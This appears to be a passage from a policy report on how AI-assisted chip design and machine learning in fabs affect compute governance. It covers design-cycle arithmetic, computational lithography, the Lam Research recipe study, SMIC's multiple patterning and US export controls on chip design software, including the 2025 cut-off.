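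Time is the easiest part of this to test. Let D be the months of design, M the months of manufacture and testing, and s how many times faster AI makes the design work. The whole project then takes:

$$T = \frac{D}{s} + M$$

If a chip took 18 months to design and 8 months to manufacture and test, the project would take 26 months. Halving the design time would shorten it to 17 months, or by about a third. Cutting design to two weeks, as Architect Labs did, would bring it to about 8.5 months. Even if design took no time, manufacture and testing would still take 8 months, so AI-assisted design could make the project at most 3.25 times faster.

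For Jalapeño, by contrast, manufacture, testing and software already take longer than design. Design took nine months, and first deployment was planned for about 13 months after tape-out. Cutting design to two weeks would shorten the total from about 22 months to about 13.5. Any further time savings would have to come from manufacturing and laboratory testing.

A company can partly avoid this limit by overlapping its projects, so that new chips arrive often even though each one takes a long time. OpenAI was well into its second generation and had started shaping a third before the first entered service. But engineers then have to start designing the second generation before they learn how the first performs in use, which is a large part of what they are supposed to learn from the loop.

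The size of each improvement matters as much as how quickly it arrives. Suppose AI's circuit improvements add 5% to the computing power of each generation, which is close to what the Jalapeño savings might be. After five generations the total gain is 1.05<sup>5</sup>, or 28%. Software improved much faster in the same project, and those gains didn't require manufacturing new chips. AI-written kernels for parts of one model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than versions by OpenAI's own experts. Shan and colleagues also saw throughput more than double at some response speeds in under two weeks.

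There are reasons to expect larger hardware gains. OpenAI's recent work with AMD suggests that AI is now much better at circuit design than GPT-4o was. AI systems like Redwood's could also try many whole architectures, which have more room for improvement than a multiplier. Mirhoseini adds that designers now have to guess what AI models will look like years ahead, and a short design cycle would let them fit the chip to the model. But Jalapeño ran three models well even though they weren't in its original production plan, so a flexible chip can already get much of that benefit.

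The loop probably works, but more slowly than its name suggests, and chip design alone is unlikely to make it run away. This is fairly good news for governments. Davidson and colleagues expect a software-only loop to concentrate power in one company or country by default, and a loop that includes chip production to spread across many countries and industries. Every hardware step also leaves evidence in a foundry's order books, whereas a company can improve its software without outsiders knowing.

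### Who can now design a competitive chip

| | Jalapeño | Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Architects | OpenAI's hardware team, hired from mid-2024 | Two people |
| AI's share of the design | Arithmetic circuits, faster checking, kernels | All RTL, verification and software |
| Commercial EDA tools | Sign-off | Verification |
| Layout | Broadcom | None announced |
| Manufacture | TSMC, 3 nm | None; runs on an AMD FPGA |
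| Memory and packaging | HBM4 and CoWoS | None yet |

OpenAI has shown that a newcomer can build a competitive inference chip on the first attempt, which Shan and colleagues say rarely happens. Its success is weaker evidence that AI made this possible, because OpenAI could also hire experienced people, pay Broadcom and commit to buying chips on a huge scale. Other rich companies have found this difficult even with more time, and Shan and colleagues cite Meta and Microsoft as examples. Perhaps a dozen companies could follow OpenAI's route, including Anthropic, which confirmed in August that it wants its own chip design team.

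Redwood is the better evidence that AI can replace design labour. If two architects can really specify a working accelerator and leave the rest to AI, then RTL and verification will stop being a barrier for small chips within a few years, and probably sooner for simple ones. An architect still has to decide what to build, and few people can do that well. Nobody has yet shown that the method scales to a die as large as Jalapeño's, where layout and the links between chips cause many of the problems.

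Both projects used commercial EDA tools, so neither shows that a chip can be designed without the firms that sell them. Jalapeño also needed a leading foundry, and a manufactured Redwood would need at least an ordinary one. Cost also limits manufacturing. Architect Labs' $24 million seed round was too small to buy one set of masks on an advanced process. Masks for 8 nm are cheaper, but a startup that can produce a new design every two days can still afford to manufacture very few of its designs.

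## Machine learning in lithography and factory processes

OpenAI's Jalapeño took longer to manufacture, test and deploy than to design, so faster design can shorten such a project only to a limited extent. Factories use machine learning too, and it could matter to compute governance in three ways. Faster calculation lets a factory prepare new chips sooner. Better tuning gets more working chips out of the machines a factory already owns. And if software could make up for a machine that a factory can't buy, export controls on chipmaking equipment would be much less effective. The evidence is strong for faster calculation, moderate for better tuning and very thin for making up for a missing machine.

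### Printing a pattern with light

A factory builds a chip in dozens of layers and prints the pattern of each one by photolithography:

1. A machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a film that changes chemically where light strikes it.
2. A scanner shines light through the mask for that layer, and its optics project the image onto the wafer at a quarter of the size.
3. A developer fluid washes away the part of the film that the light changed.
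4. An etching machine removes the material that the remaining film doesn't cover, usually with a plasma (an electrically charged gas).
5. Another machine strips off the film, and the factory adds material for the next layer.

The finest pattern that one exposure can print depends mostly on the scanner:

$$\text{pitch} = 2\,k_1\,\frac{\lambda}{\mathrm{NA}}$$

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA (numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k<sub>1</sub> reflects how well the factory handles everything else, including the mask and the photoresist. Its physical minimum is 0.25 for a single exposure.

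Older scanners use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of them, immersion scanners, have a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. With a wavelength of 193 nm and a k<sub>1</sub> of 0.28, they print a pitch of about 80 nm. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner uses light of 13.5 nm with an NA of 0.33, so the same k<sub>1</sub> gives a pitch of about 23 nm, though factories usually print coarser pitches. Only ASML sells EUV scanners, and export controls have kept them out of China.

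### Why engineers distort the mask

Many features on a modern chip are much smaller than the 193 nm wavelength of deep-ultraviolet light, which spreads as it passes through openings that small. Square corners come out round, lines come out short, and the width of a line depends on how close its neighbours are. A mask that exactly matches the intended circuit would therefore print it incorrectly. Engineers use computational lithography software to calculate a distorted mask that compensates for these errors.

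The usual method is optical proximity correction (OPC). The software cuts the edges of each shape into short segments and simulates what the mask would print. It then measures how far each printed edge lies from its target, a gap that engineers call the edge placement error. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VPEvolve*, define it as:

$$\mathrm{EPE} = (q - p)\cdot n$$

Here p is a point on the target edge, q is the matching point on the printed outline, and n is a unit vector pointing straight out from the edge. If the printed edge falls 4 nm inside its target, the error is −4 nm, and the software moves that segment of the mask outwards. Moving one segment changes the light that reaches its neighbours, so the software simulates the whole area again and repeats the correction. It also checks that the pattern still prints correctly under small drifts in focus and exposure, and that a mask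 maker can produce the shapes.

Engineers often add assist features to the mask. These are bars too thin to print, and they steady the image of the lines beside them. Inverse lithography, a more ambitious method, starts from the wanted pattern and calculates a mask that would produce it. Such masks often have curved shapes and take far more computing to design. A leading chip has trillions of shapes across its layers, and Nvidia calls computational lithography the most computationally intensive workload in chip manufacturing.

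### What cuLitho changed at TSMC

Nvidia's cuLitho is a software library that moves these calculations from CPUs to GPUs. In 2024 Nvidia announced that TSMC was putting it into production, and that 350 systems built on H100 chips could do the work of 40,000 CPU systems. In joint tests, the two companies measured a 45-fold speedup for curved masks and a nearly 60-fold speedup for traditional ones. Nvidia later quoted speedups of up to 25-fold with its newer Blackwell chips and 20-fold at Samsung.

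Most of this work is ordinary physics calculation on faster hardware. The exception is a step that Nvidia also introduced in 2024, in which a generative model proposes a nearly finished mask and conventional physics software corrects it. This step doubled the speed again. The design agents work similarly, since their proposals also have to pass a conventional tool.

The most recent figure is much smaller. Nvidia (2026) reports that cuLitho gives TSMC a 20–50% improvement in cost effectiveness or cycle time over CPUs, at the same cost of ownership. A GPU system costs many times as much as a CPU server, so counting the servers it replaces overstates the saving. The speedups may also apply to only part of the job. If one-third of the work ran 45 times faster and the rest ran at the same speed, the whole job would run about 1.5 times faster. If only one-sixth did, it would run about 1.2 times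 faster. TSMC may also have used some of the gain for more demanding corrections. Whatever the reason for the gap, 20–50% is a better guide than 45-fold to what a factory gets from cuLitho.

Export controls on AI chips are unlikely to deny a factory this gain. With the usual eight GPUs each, 350 H100 systems contain 2,800 chips, while a large AI training cluster contains tens of thousands. The software may be easier to withhold, because Nvidia controls cuLitho and US and European vendors sell the main correction tools.

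### Engineers against algorithms at Lam Research

Etching needs a recipe, a list of settings such as pressure, power, gas flow and temperature. In a 2023 *Nature* paper from the US equipment maker Lam Research, *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues tested whether algorithms could find a good recipe more cheaply than engineers. One real experiment costs more than $1,000 in wafers, machine time and electron microscopy. Engineers therefore try only about a hundred of potentially trillions of recipes, which leaves an algorithm very little data to learn from.

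The researchers turned the problem into a game that simulated a single step, etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. The simulator was calibrated with real data. For each recipe, a player chose 11 settings and got back six measurements and a cross-section image of the hole. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000, and each batch of recipes another $1,000. The winner was the player who met the target on all the measurements for the least money. About one in 33,000 random recipes met the target.

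Three senior engineers with more than seven years' experience and three junior engineers with less than one played the game. All six had doctorates. They usually changed only one or two settings at a time, and they all improved quickly at first, then struggled to get every measurement right at once. The senior engineers made the same progress as the juniors for about half the cost. The winner spent $105,000, enough for about 84 recipes at the group's average of four per batch.

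The algorithms were three kinds of Bayesian optimisation, which some layout-tuning software also uses. None contained any prior information about etching. Each began with 32 random recipes, which cost at least $33,000, and then chose further recipes one at a time. The researchers ran each algorithm 100 times and stopped any run whose cost reached the expert's $105,000. One run that they let continue past the limit met the target at $739,000.

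They then tried what they called "human first–computer last". The algorithm received the winning engineer's early results and a narrower range of settings to search, then made every later choice. They tested five handover points, from A (earliest) to E (latest).

| Who chose the recipes | Result |
|---|---|
| Expert alone | $105,000 |
| Algorithms alone | 13 of 300 runs beat the expert |
| Expert to point A, then an algorithm | 20%, 43% and 42% of runs beat the expert |
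| Expert to point C, then the best algorithm | Median cost $52,000 |
| Random guesses, full range of settings | Under 0.2% chance of beating the expert |
| Random guesses, the expert's narrower range | About 13% chance of beating the expert |

The last row suggests that much of the expert's contribution was narrowing the search range. Random guessing within the expert's range would win about 13% of the time, while the best algorithm searching the full range won 11% of the time.

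Total cost was lowest when the expert handed over to the algorithm at an intermediate point. At point A the algorithms had too little data, so their costs were usually higher than the expert's. After point C the total rose again because the expert's extra experiments gave the algorithm little more useful information. Kanarik and colleagues conclude that people should do the rough tuning and algorithms the fine tuning.

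The study simulated one step, and its headline figure depends on one engineer's data. Other pairings of person and algorithm saved different amounts, and the researchers don't know how to predict the best handover point. Real machines also drift. The money saved is modest. If a new process needed 500 such recipes and each saved $53,000, the total would be $26.5 million, less than the cost of one set of advanced masks. Fewer experiments could also save months, which would probably matter more to a factory trying to start production.

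### Recipes, defects and yield since then

Later work has moved onto real machines and towards algorithms that don't need an expert to start them off. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) describes a method that its developers found more efficient than both Lam's hybrid approach and human engineers. In their experiments, Bayesian optimisation without human help failed to find a correct recipe, which agrees with Lam's result.

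The best test on real equipment is of laser dicing, which cuts a finished wafer into separate chips. In *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025) ran their method on an industrial machine made by ASMPT, which employs some of the team. Adapting the machine to a new product normally takes an expert two to four weeks. The algorithm adjusted 11 settings across three laser passes. It began with quick optical measurements and used the slow test, which breaks the chips, only later.

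On production wafers, the algorithm's recipe produced chips as strong as those cut with the expert's recipe and ran 34% faster, and the machine needed only a technician to operate it. An expert then improved the recipe further, whereas at Lam the person went first and the algorithm last. Perhaps the best order depends on how well a limited search can cover the possible settings. Dicing happens after the circuits are complete, so a faster cut raises output without making the circuits finer.

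Language models may be able to supply some of the knowledge that Lam's algorithms lacked. VPEvolve, from Li, Dong and colleagues, revises OPC recipes, which can contain tens of thousands of lines of local rules for awkward patterns. The model reads process manuals, examines errors in the simulated print and proposes a change. A Siemens tool simulates the result, and the model updates a written record of what worked and under what conditions.

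The researchers tested VPEvolve on 20 small patches of layout for an academic 45 nm process, with ten trials per patch. The average worst edge error fell from 18.3 to 5.4 nm on the layer that forms the transistor gates, and from 22.1 to 15.7 nm on the first metal layer. Bayesian optimisation, which could adjust only a fixed list of settings, barely improved either layer (17.9 and 21.8 nm). VPEvolve needed only four H100 GPUs and an open-weight model. However, the 20 patches cover about 0.002 square millimetres in total, the researchers printed no wafers, and the loop depended on commercial software from Siemens.

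Small improvements in a factory matter because errors multiply. If each step leaves a chip intact with probability p, and the steps are independent, the share of good chips after n steps is:

$$Y = p^{\,n}$$

*DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems* (2026) gives a range of 1,000 to 2,000 steps for processes of 16 nm and below, compared with 200 to 500 for older ones. In a process with 1,500 steps, raising the success rate per step from 99.95% to 99.99% would raise the yield from 47% to 86%, so a factory would get about 80% more working chips from the same wafers. A government that estimated chip output from wafer counts alone would miss this increase, so it would need yield data too.

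Finding the faulty step is hard because one batch of 25 wafers can generate hundreds of gigabytes of measurements, logs and inspection images. The 2026 paper proposes combining conventional machine learning with a language model that helps engineers sift through this data. TSMC already uses machine learning on hundreds of thousands of process parameters to reduce variation, and image-recognition models to classify defects. In its announcement, Nvidia calls the reduction significant but gives no figure for it or for yield. Factories closely guard their yield numbers, so the effect could be large without outsiders knowing.

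Machine learning in lithography and factory processes probably favours established manufacturers. A company that has run a process for years has records of thousands of past faults to train models on, while a newcomer has to produce faulty wafers before it can learn from them.

### Can software replace an EUV scanner?

Better software can lower k<sub>1</sub> but can't change the wavelength. Even with a perfect mask and process, and k<sub>1</sub> at its minimum of 0.25, the smallest pitch an immersion scanner can print would fall only from 80 nm to about 71 nm. EUV can print much smaller pitches in one exposure.

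Factories without EUV get finer lines through multiple patterning. In one version, the factory prints a set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and then removes the original lines. The remaining coatings form twice as many lines at half the pitch, and doing this twice divides the pitch by four. The extra steps take time, and small alignment errors add up.

SMIC, China's largest foundry, has gone furthest without EUV lithography. A teardown reported in TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip uses SMIC's N+3 process, which does not use EUV. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, measured its density at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an older process that does use EUV. The fins of SMIC's transistors are about 32 nm apart, which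 is consistent with printing lines 128 nm apart and dividing that spacing by four.

Ahmad and Wagner attribute the density to aggressive multiple patterning and to SMIC and its customers changing the circuit cells and the process together. This approach has substantial drawbacks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, lists larger dies, lower yields and longer manufacturing times. The chip also trails its rivals. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work on 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core does on 4.5 watts, although some of that gap comes from Huawei's design.

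A chip teardown shows what a factory built but very little about how its engineers found the process settings. SMIC may well use machine learning to find them, but there is no public evidence that machine learning was how it reached its N+3 process.

The closest documented case is Micron, an American memory manufacturer. *1γ (1-gamma) DDR5 DRAM* (2025) credits computational lithography and multiple patterning with overcoming the limits of Micron's scanners on an earlier generation, 1-alpha, which increased bit density by 28%. Neither 1-alpha nor its successor, 1-beta, used EUV. Micron describes its factories as AI-driven, but that is too vague to show what AI contributed. The company had full access to Western equipment and software, and when it adopted EUV for 1-gamma, it got over 30% more bits per wafer than with 1-beta. Computation therefore helped a skilled manufacturer delay buying EUV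 scanners.

Machine learning could still be more valuable to a factory without EUV than to TSMC. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future SMIC process could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, similar to TSMC's 5 nm process, by putting more layers through quadruple patterning. Each extra step tightens the tolerances, and Lam's algorithms did better than its expert when tolerances were tight. More exposures also mean more masks to correct. If machine learning did help in this way, outsiders would probably first see better yields on existing machines, long before anyone could print a finer pattern in one exposure.

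### How firm is the manufacturing chokepoint?

The case for treating manufacturing as the firmest chokepoint is that the machines are hard to build and, as Barnett points out, new processes have taken decades to mature. Barnett also calls the concentration of the supply chain a governance asset, and recommends that governments allow chipmaking equipment only into countries likely to accept future inspection. An EUV scanner has more than 100,000 components, and ASML draws on 5,100 suppliers, according to Low, Turner and Dean (2026) in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Based on ASML's history, they expect China to produce EUV machines at commercial scale in the late 2030s and immersion scanners in the mid-2030s.

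About a month after the immersion forecast appeared, The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* reported that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun mass production, which casts some doubt on the forecast. The report deserves some caution because it relied on one anonymous source and, according to Tom's Hardware, an immersion scanner that another Chinese firm, SMEE, announced in 2023 never went into use. Production is also still some way from commercial scale. Tom's Hardware puts Chinese output at five scanners a year, compared with ASML's 130, and says China's EUV prototype has yet to make a chip. Even so, Chinese factories bought 35% of their equipment from domestic firms in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, so the gap with foreign suppliers is narrower for other machines than for scanners.

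The historical record may also mislead, because people did nearly all of the past work. TSMC now runs some chemistry simulations 50 times faster on GPUs, and AI systems are doing a growing share of research in many fields. If AI halved the time needed for every stage of a 20-year development, it would take ten years, which would change a government's plans. The obstacle, which Lam's researchers ran into, is that models working near the target need fresh data from real wafers and machines. AI can reduce the number of experiments, but somebody still has to build and run the equipment. AI will therefore probably speed up improvements to existing processes more than the invention of new machines.

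A country can also weaken the lever without having the best process. Ahmad and Wagner note that Chinese chips could matter strategically without matching TSMC's, if they become good enough for running AI models. They report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese foundry group at the government's direction, so sanctions on SMIC alone will be less effective than they once were.

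Much of China's advanced production still depends on ASML. *Lithography War*, a pseudonymous analysis (@lithos_graphein, 2026), estimates that about 350 of ASML's advanced lithography machines are running in China and need its parts and service. The MATCH Act, part of the US Senate's defence bill, would ban sales of immersion scanners to China, and the Senate version would also end servicing. Machine learning could help Chinese engineers spot a failing part early and correct a scanner as it drifts, but they would still need a replacement part.

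## US export controls on chip design software

Chip design software needs updates and support, much as a lithography machine needs spare parts and service. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens develop most of this software in the United States, so the US government can restrict its export. In 2025 the government stopped most sales to China for about six weeks. Design agents may give it a new way to restrict exports, because vendors now offer some of them as online services.

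### How software counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence. Letting someone in China download a program counts as an export, just as shipping it there on a disc would. BIS can restrict a program because of what it does or who is buying it, and it can also impose restrictions by writing to the seller.

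Export restrictions based on a program's function use the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a code. In 3D006, for example, the 3 stands for electronics and the D for software. An E instead of the D would mean technology, such as technical data and know-how. A chart of countries shows where the item needs a licence. Ordinary design tools have the code 3D991, and a seller normally needs no licence to send them to a commercial customer in China.

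Restrictions on buyers use the Entity List, an export blacklist, and depend on sellers knowing who their customers are. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary sold or lent design tools and technology 56 times between 2015 and 2020 to "Central South CAD Center", despite knowing that this was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the list. The bureau fined Cadence $95 million in July 2025, almost ten years after the first violation. Because penalties can come this long after the software is installed, a government can't rely on them alone.

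BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that certain sales now need a licence. Ignoring the letter violates export control rules. BIS doesn't have to publish a rule first, so this is its fastest option.

### The 2022 rule on the newest transistors

A transistor is a switch whose gate controls the current through a channel. In most advanced chips of the past decade, the gate covers three sides of a thin, fin-shaped channel. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel completely, which gives better control and wastes less current. Chipmakers need this design at the newest process nodes. Samsung adopted it at 3 nm and TSMC at 2 nm, according to Caixin's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025).

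In December 2021, the governments of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls, agreed to control design software for gate-all-around transistors. The United States adopted this control in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022), published on 15 August. The rule's software entry, 3D006, took effect on 14 October.

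The entry covers software "specially designed" for developing chips with gate-all-around transistors. The software must also be specially designed for at least one of two jobs:

- taking a design from RTL to GDSII, the file format in which a finished layout goes to the foundry
- optimising power or timing rules

The control applies whether or not the vendor sends a foundry's process design kit with the tool. Simulators that only check RTL seem to fall outside it.

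It is hard to tell whether a tool is specially designed for one kind of transistor, because the same layout program may handle several. BIS acknowledged this in the rule and asked the industry which features, such as particular kinds of routing or timing analysis, matter most for gate-all-around circuits.

The rule has little effect on Chinese AI chips made in China, because SMIC's most advanced process still uses FinFET transistors and designing for it doesn't require the controlled tools. The rule matters more to a Chinese company that wants to use a foreign foundry's newest process, and to any Chinese foundry developing its own gate-all-around transistors.

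AI makes the "specially designed" test harder to apply. An agent that a vendor builds to meet timing targets on 2 nm chips would probably need a licence. A general-purpose language model that can operate the same layout tool probably wouldn't, because its developer didn't design it for that purpose. GPT-Synopsys, a joint model from OpenAI and Synopsys, would fall in between, since it specialises in chip design but presumably covers many kinds of transistor.

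### The cut-off of May to July 2025

The 2025 restrictions were much broader. BIS wrote to Cadence and Siemens on 23 May, and Synopsys received its letter on 29 May. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), Cadence now needed a licence to supply software classified as 3D991, or the related technology, to anyone in China or to Chinese military users elsewhere. BIS cited the risk that the tools would be put to military use.

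BIS had normally used such letters to stop sales of particular items to particular customers or destinations. Kirkland & Ellis, a law firm, considered it new to treat all of China as the risk. The letters bound only the companies that received them, so smaller American vendors could legally keep selling.

By 29 May, Chinese customers could no longer download Cadence's software or Siemens' layout checker, Calibre, but a source at a Chinese chip designer told Caixin that Synopsys' software was still available that day. Schnitger Corp's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China* (2025) notes that Synopsys withdrew its financial forecasts a day after discussing them with investors, and cites a Reuters report that the company then stopped taking new Chinese orders. Cadence kept its forecasts and asked BIS to clarify the requirements.

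China accounts for 16.15% of Synopsys' revenue, or $990 million, according to *Code V*, an encyclopedia article about the company. That implies total revenue of about $6.1 billion, which matches Synopsys' 2024 financial year. At that rate, revenue from China over the 34 days between Synopsys' two letters would be about $92 million, though the company would have lost less because existing contracts continued.

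BIS withdrew the restrictions on 2 July. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025) links the decision to a deal reached less than a month earlier, in which China agreed to ease its curbs on critical mineral exports and the United States agreed to lift some of its controls. Synopsys (2025) began restoring access on 2 July. On 3 July, *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025) announced that Siemens had resumed sales and support in China.

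The withdrawal covered only the letters. The 2022 rule on gate-all-around tools and the Entity List stayed in force.

### What stops and what keeps working

BIS did not order anyone to switch off software that Chinese engineers had already installed. The effect of a cut-off therefore depends on how much a customer needs from the vendor from week to week:

| What the customer uses | After a cut-off |
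|---|---|
| Installed tools with a current licence | Keep working until the licence expires |
| Updates and patches | Stop at once |
| Help from the vendor's engineers | Stops at once |
| Tool support for a new factory process | Stops at once, though existing processes still work |
| Pirated copies | Keep working, without updates or help |
| Agents that run on a provider's servers | Stop at once if the provider blocks the customer |

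Support for new processes probably matters most to a company at the leading edge. Foundries supply their own process design kits, and the 2025 letters did not go to foundries. But design software vendors work closely with foundries to build each kit into their tools (Reinsch and Junusova, *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, 2025). A customer with last year's version of a tool might receive a kit that the tool can't use properly. A company designing for a process that has been stable for years would lose much less.

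Licences expire slowly. Suppose every customer has a three-year licence and the renewal dates are spread evenly. If the cut-off lasts t months, the share of customers who lose their tools is:

$$\text{share} = \frac{t}{36}$$

Fewer than 4% of licenses would come up for renewal during a 40-day cut-off, compared with a third during a full year. So the 2025 letters were in force long enough to interrupt support and new orders, but too briefly to stop much design work. Chinese customers who saw a longer cut-off coming could also renew early.

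### Refusing an online service

Customers of a hosted agent such as GPT-Synopsys have no copy to keep or pirate, so a cut-off takes effect the same day, regardless of the contract date.

Pricing may push more customers towards online access. Liu (2026) reports in *Synopsys CEO eyes subscription-plus-token model in AI Agentic era* that the company's chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, is considering a subscription plus a charge for tokens. A vendor that charges by the token has to measure each customer's use, so it has a record that it lacks when a program runs unobserved on the customer's own machines. The vendor could then see a sudden jump in use by an unknown small company.

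US export controls on software were written for cases where someone sends a copy, so they may not cover an engineer in China who uses a program on a foreign server without receiving one. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend export control powers to remote and cloud access. The House of Representatives has passed it.

BIS has moved in this direction for AI hardware with its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China. The agency says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants controls on remote access to match those on physical shipments more closely. The rule took effect on 19 November,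 according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and also gives foundries fewer ways to accept advanced designs from companies that the US government hasn't approved. Its main changes concern chips, and none adds a control on design software.

In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models because of their hacking abilities. It could presumably try the same with a hosted chip design model, though it would have to explain why better circuit design is a comparable danger.

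Online delivery has limits as a control point even if the law is updated to cover it. A buyer could open an account under an alias like the one in the Cadence case, or through a shell company in a third country, which would be harder to detect. Engineers who lose access to an agent can also work without it or connect a Chinese language model to their installed tools. The agent would be a stronger lever if a whole design depended on it, as at Architect Labs, where two people write the specification and AI does the rest. But after their experience in 2025, Chinese companies may avoid depending that heavily on a service that a foreign government can cut off in a day.

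### Synopsys looks for Chinese AI partners

Synopsys wants to offer a product similar to GPT-Synopsys in China. According to 凤凰网, its chief product management officer, Ravi Subramanian, told Nikkei Asia in October 2026 that the company was exploring partnerships with Chinese AI labs to build tools for the Chinese market. Subramanian said that chip companies now need to finish a complete design in under a year and are running more projects at once, so they need AI tools to keep up.

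快科技's *芯片设计变天！EDA龙头新思科技探索与中国AI实验室合作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes Synopsys's plan to explore working with Chinese AI labs as an attempt to keep a presence in China within the limits that Washington sets. Asked about export controls, Subramanian said that Synopsys has to follow US government rules and that China has growth drivers of its own. Synopsys hasn't announced a partner, and the plan may never get beyond exploration.

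If the plan goes ahead, the American company would still control the design tools, but a Chinese lab would control the model that runs them. If the US then cut off exports of the tools, updates to them would stop, but the model would keep working. By then the model might also have learned a lot about using design software, and some of that skill would carry over to Chinese tools.

Customers would also have more reason to stay with Synopsys, since the agent would work best with the software it trained on. It matters to the US government whether the lab can train on the tools or only connect to them, and whose computers run the combined product. A licence could set conditions on both, but ordinary 3D991 tools generally don't need one.

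### Does a cut-off speed up replacement?

Reinsch and Junusova argue that the controls defeat their own purpose by pushing China to build its own design software. They estimate that the three big vendors' share of the Chinese market fell from around 90% in around 2019 to nearly 70% in 2025, and that controls in the last two years of that period sped up the shift away from American technology.

The size of that fall is uncertain, because the same report elsewhere puts the three vendors' share at over 80%, and Caixin gives 80–90%. Even if the share did fall by 20 points, the fall would have several causes, since China was subsidising its chip industry before the 2022 rule and would probably have continued without it.

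But there is good reason to think a long cut-off would help Chinese vendors more than subsidies do. Design software improves when engineers use it on real chips and report what goes wrong. As long as Chinese companies can buy Synopsys or Cadence tools, few will risk an expensive set of masks on a weaker local tool. If they can't buy foreign tools, local vendors get paying customers and a supply of difficult designs to learn from. Caixin also quotes Ethan Qi of Counterpoint Research as saying that design software is easier to develop than other chipmaking tools.

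The American vendors would lose some of the revenue that funds the research keeping them ahead. Reinsch and Junusova note that such companies spend over 30% of their revenue on research. At that rate, Synopsys' $990 million from China pays for about $300 million of research a year.

The case for restricting design software anyway is that a delay can be worthwhile. American Action Forum notes that Western export controls during the Cold War slowed the other side's technology without stopping it, and recommends judging today's controls by the same standard. AI may make a delay more valuable. If a chip takes two years to design, a customer who goes a year without new tools loses half a generation. If agents cut the design time to under a year, as Subramanian expects, the same customer loses at least a full generation. But agents could also help Chinese programmers write replacement tools sooner,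 which would shorten the delay.

The 2025 cut-off was a poor way to slow Chinese chip design because it gave every Chinese customer a reason to find another supplier and ended before most of them had lost anything important. It may have been more useful as leverage in the minerals deal. If so, its timing depended on trade talks, and a government that wants to limit AI chips by restricting design software would have to be willing to keep the restriction in place when a trading partner offers something for its removal.

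## China's own design tools and the limit set by its factories

Chinese designers who lose access to American software can turn to domestic vendors, tools Huawei developed for itself, or free software. No public evidence shows that any of these matches Synopsys's or Cadence's tools for designing a leading AI chip. AI may help close that gap, but a better design produces more computing power only if a factory can make the chip. US rules have made foreign foundries reluctant to accept advanced designs from China, so most of those designs would have to go to SMIC, the country's largest foundry.

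### What Chinese designers can use without US tools

Empyrean Technology in Beijing is China's leading vendor of chip design software. According to 中财网's *AI+EDA Agentic时代开启 国产龙头蓄势爆发* (2026), a summary of a stockbroker's research note, its tools cover the whole process of full-custom design, in which engineers draw a circuit transistor by transistor. Companies design analog circuits and memory this way, but the logic of an AI chip is far too big for it and goes through the digital steps of RTL, synthesis, placement and routing. According to the same note, Primarius is strong in memory circuits and Semitronix in equipment and software for improving yield, but all three companies are still filling gaps in digital design and manufacturing tools. The reported gaps deserve more weight than the praise, because brokers have reason to be generous about companies whose shares they recommend.

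Empyrean is buying some of the design tools it lacks. In November 2026 it planned to pay about $33 million for control of Easy-Logic, according to *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps* (Li, 2026). Easy-Logic specialises in logic optimisation, which means rewriting a circuit to do the same job with fewer or faster gates. Empyrean's latest deals also target gaps in verification and in placement and routing, according to *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (Li, 2026). Together these are most of the steps in designing a digital chip. The American vendors also grew by buying smaller firms, so the strategy is sensible. But Easy-Logic's price is less than the cost of one set of advanced masks, which suggests that money isn't the main obstacle. It is probably harder to make separately written tools produce timing estimates that match each other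 and a foundry's measurements.

Univista, a Shanghai company, focuses on digital design. In March 2026 it released a design agent, UDA 2.0, which it says can write, verify, correct and optimise RTL (环球网's *国产数字EDA龙头发布首个EDA智能体工具,开启芯片设计智能体新时代* (2026)). The agent runs on Univista's own tools, so an American vendor can't disable it by withdrawing a licence. However, the company describes only RTL work, and a customer would still need other software to produce the layout.

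Huawei's in-house tools are the hardest to assess. In 2023 its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said that the company and its Chinese partners had developed design tools for 14 nm and older processes. Huawei has since released chips on much finer SMIC processes, including the Kirin 9030 phone chip on N+3. It does not say whether its engineers have extended their own tools to those processes or still use old copies of American ones.

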